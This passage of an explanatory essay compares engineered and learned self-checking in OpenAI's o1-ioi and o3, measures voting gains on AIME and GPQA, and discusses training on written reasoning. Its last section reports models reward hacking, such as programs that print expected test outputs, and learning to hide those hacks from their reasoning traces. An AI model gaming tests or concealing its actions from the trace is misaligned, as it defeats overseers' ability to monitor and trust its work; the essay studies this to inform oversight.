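The extra training added 134 points and the full procedure added 407. About 70% of the procedure's gain came from rejecting programs that failed the public examples. This is surprising because o1-ioi had learned to run its own code and could in principle have done that check itself. If it could run code in this test, it either skipped the check too often or failed to fix the errors it found.

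### o3's own checks

For o3, OpenAI dropped the hand-built procedure. The model received each olympiad problem whole and wrote 1,024 solutions to it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold threshold.

OpenAI noticed that o3 often used its own checking strategy when a solution was hard to verify. It wrote a second program that tries every possibility, which is slow but easy to get right, and compared the outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit. In the printed example, o3 ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters. The outputs matched every time, so the example doesn't show o3 correcting an error. OpenAI observed that this strategy partly reproduces what engineers had built for o1-ioi, where software also compared programs by running them on generated inputs.

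This is the closest comparison of engineered and learned strategies that a developer has published. Both systems come from the same line of OpenAI models and faced the same problems under the same submission limit. One relied on a hand-built procedure outside the model, while o3 did much of its checking inside its trace. OpenAI concludes that o3's learned techniques made the hand-built procedure unnecessary.

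The result supports that conclusion for practical purposes, but it doesn't isolate the strategy's effect. o3 had considerably more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that took the olympiad test had more recent training data. OpenAI confirmed that the contest took place after the training data ended and searched for leaked problems, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the score. But a model that was better at programming overall would score higher under either approach.

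Judging by the scores, o3 seems to have been better at more than choosing among programs. According to OpenAI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs per problem, so the 362 points should be close to the most that perfect selection could have earned. o3 scored 34 points more, so some of its programs earned points that none of o1-ioi's had, whether because o3 wrote better programs from the start or because it repaired them before finishing. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by running o3 with its checks disabled or by putting o3's samples through o1-ioi's procedure.

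o3 did not work entirely without outside selection either. OpenAI still chose 50 samples out of 1,024, and a contestant keeps the best score over all submissions. The selection rule took no account of what the programs did, but it favoured attempts with more computation, which may have been the ones with more checking.

Running code also gives o3 an external check that a mathematical trace lacks. When two programs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the model doesn't have to rely on its own impression of its work. Kamoi and colleagues had found that revision works when the feedback is this reliable. The check can still miss errors, since a model that misreads the problem will probably write the same misreading into both programs. o3's success with it is also weak evidence of how well the model would catch a wrong step in a proof.

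OpenAI did not report how often o3's checks found an error or how often o3 then fixed it. Neither this paper nor the original announcement gives a fix rate or break rate for o1 or o3. The learned strategy is therefore known only from a description, one example and the final scores.

### Adding selection to o1's reasoning

OpenAI's AIME results show that a model trained to reason before answering still benefits when a separate procedure selects from its responses. With one response per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the two 2024 exams. Taking the most common answer among 64 responses raised this to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 responses with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI's detailed results also include voting scores for the two earlier models.

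| Model | One response | Vote among 64 | Share of errors removed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 22% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 35% |

Voting across separate responses removed about a third of o1's errors, a larger share than for either earlier model. On those problems o1 usually reached the right answer, but in some traces it made an error and did not correct it. If it had caught most of its avoidable errors within each trace, its responses would have agreed and voting would have added little.

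The result from 1,000 responses suggests that o1 can solve at least 93% of these problems some of the time. The scoring function selected correct answers that many of o1's individual traces did not settle on. This was easier in one respect than reaching the correct answer within a single trace, because the function could compare a thousand finished solutions, whereas a trace usually follows one line of work with its earlier mistakes still in the context.

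Voting does not always help. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it raised o1-preview's score from 73.3% to 78.3% but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and o1's score on the biology questions fell slightly. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers can be spread widely enough for the right one to win the vote even if it is fairly uncommon. With four options, wrong answers are more likely to concentrate on one choice. If o1 lacks a fact, it may also make the same mistake every time, and then neither voting nor rechecking will help.

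These gains require a lot of computation, since the vote uses 64 complete traces and the re-ranking uses 1,000. OpenAI did not compare either method with a single response that used as much computation. The figures therefore show that outside selection can add to the gains from learned deliberation, but not which is the better use of a given amount of computation.

Since o1, other developers have continued to combine hand-built selection with models trained in a similar way, though OpenAI may have found that o3 didn't need such selection on the 2024 problems. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system whose procedure resembles o1-ioi's. The system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached the gold-medal level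 at the 2025 olympiad, the first such result for a model with downloadable weights.

### Training on written reasoning

What outsiders infer from a reasoning trace depends on how closely the text follows what the model does. Google has published a case in which training made the two diverge. One training run directly optimised the model's written reasoning, and Google measured the effect on reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

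According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, a rough assumption, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Most of the change would therefore be new or newly hidden hacks. Anyone who judged the run by the wording of its traces would have thought the problem was shrinking.

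A made-up reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 if the model doesn't mention it and 0.5, after a penalty, if it does, while an honest failure earns 0. Training then makes the unmentioned shortcut more likely and both alternatives less likely, because the penalty applies only to mentioning the shortcut. If a checker detected the shortcut in the finished program and withheld the reward, neither kind of shortcut would earn more than an honest failure.

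When Google hid the reasoning from the training signal in a similar run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the text caused the model's silence about hacking. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without it. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

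The same reasoning applies to self-correction. A developer who rewarded traces for containing "wait" or "let me check" would get more of those words, whether or not the model checked anything. A developer who penalised them, perhaps to make traces shorter, might get a model that rechecks less or one that rechecks without writing that down, and a count of corrections would fall either way. An outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages these words directly, so the traces of models like R1-Zero are better, though still imperfect, evidence of what the model does. More than a tenth of the hacks in Google's run were already silent at the start, and Yu and colleagues' model learned to write placeholder text under a reward that ignored its reasoning.

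Developers may not always know which kind of training they have done. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases at Anthropic. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. The reward may have changed what the models wrote, though exposure alone doesn't establish that it did.

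OpenAI's announcement of o1 leaves a similar doubt. OpenAI had ruled out training policy compliance into the traces, but it also says in the announcement that it taught the model safety rules and how to reason about them in context, and that this made o1-preview safer. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the rules by example and never scored the wording of the reasoning, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI taught them. This uncertainty probably matters little for a trace about algebra, but it matters more for deciding whether a statement such as "I made a mistake" reflects a habit that outcomes reinforced or one that OpenAI taught.
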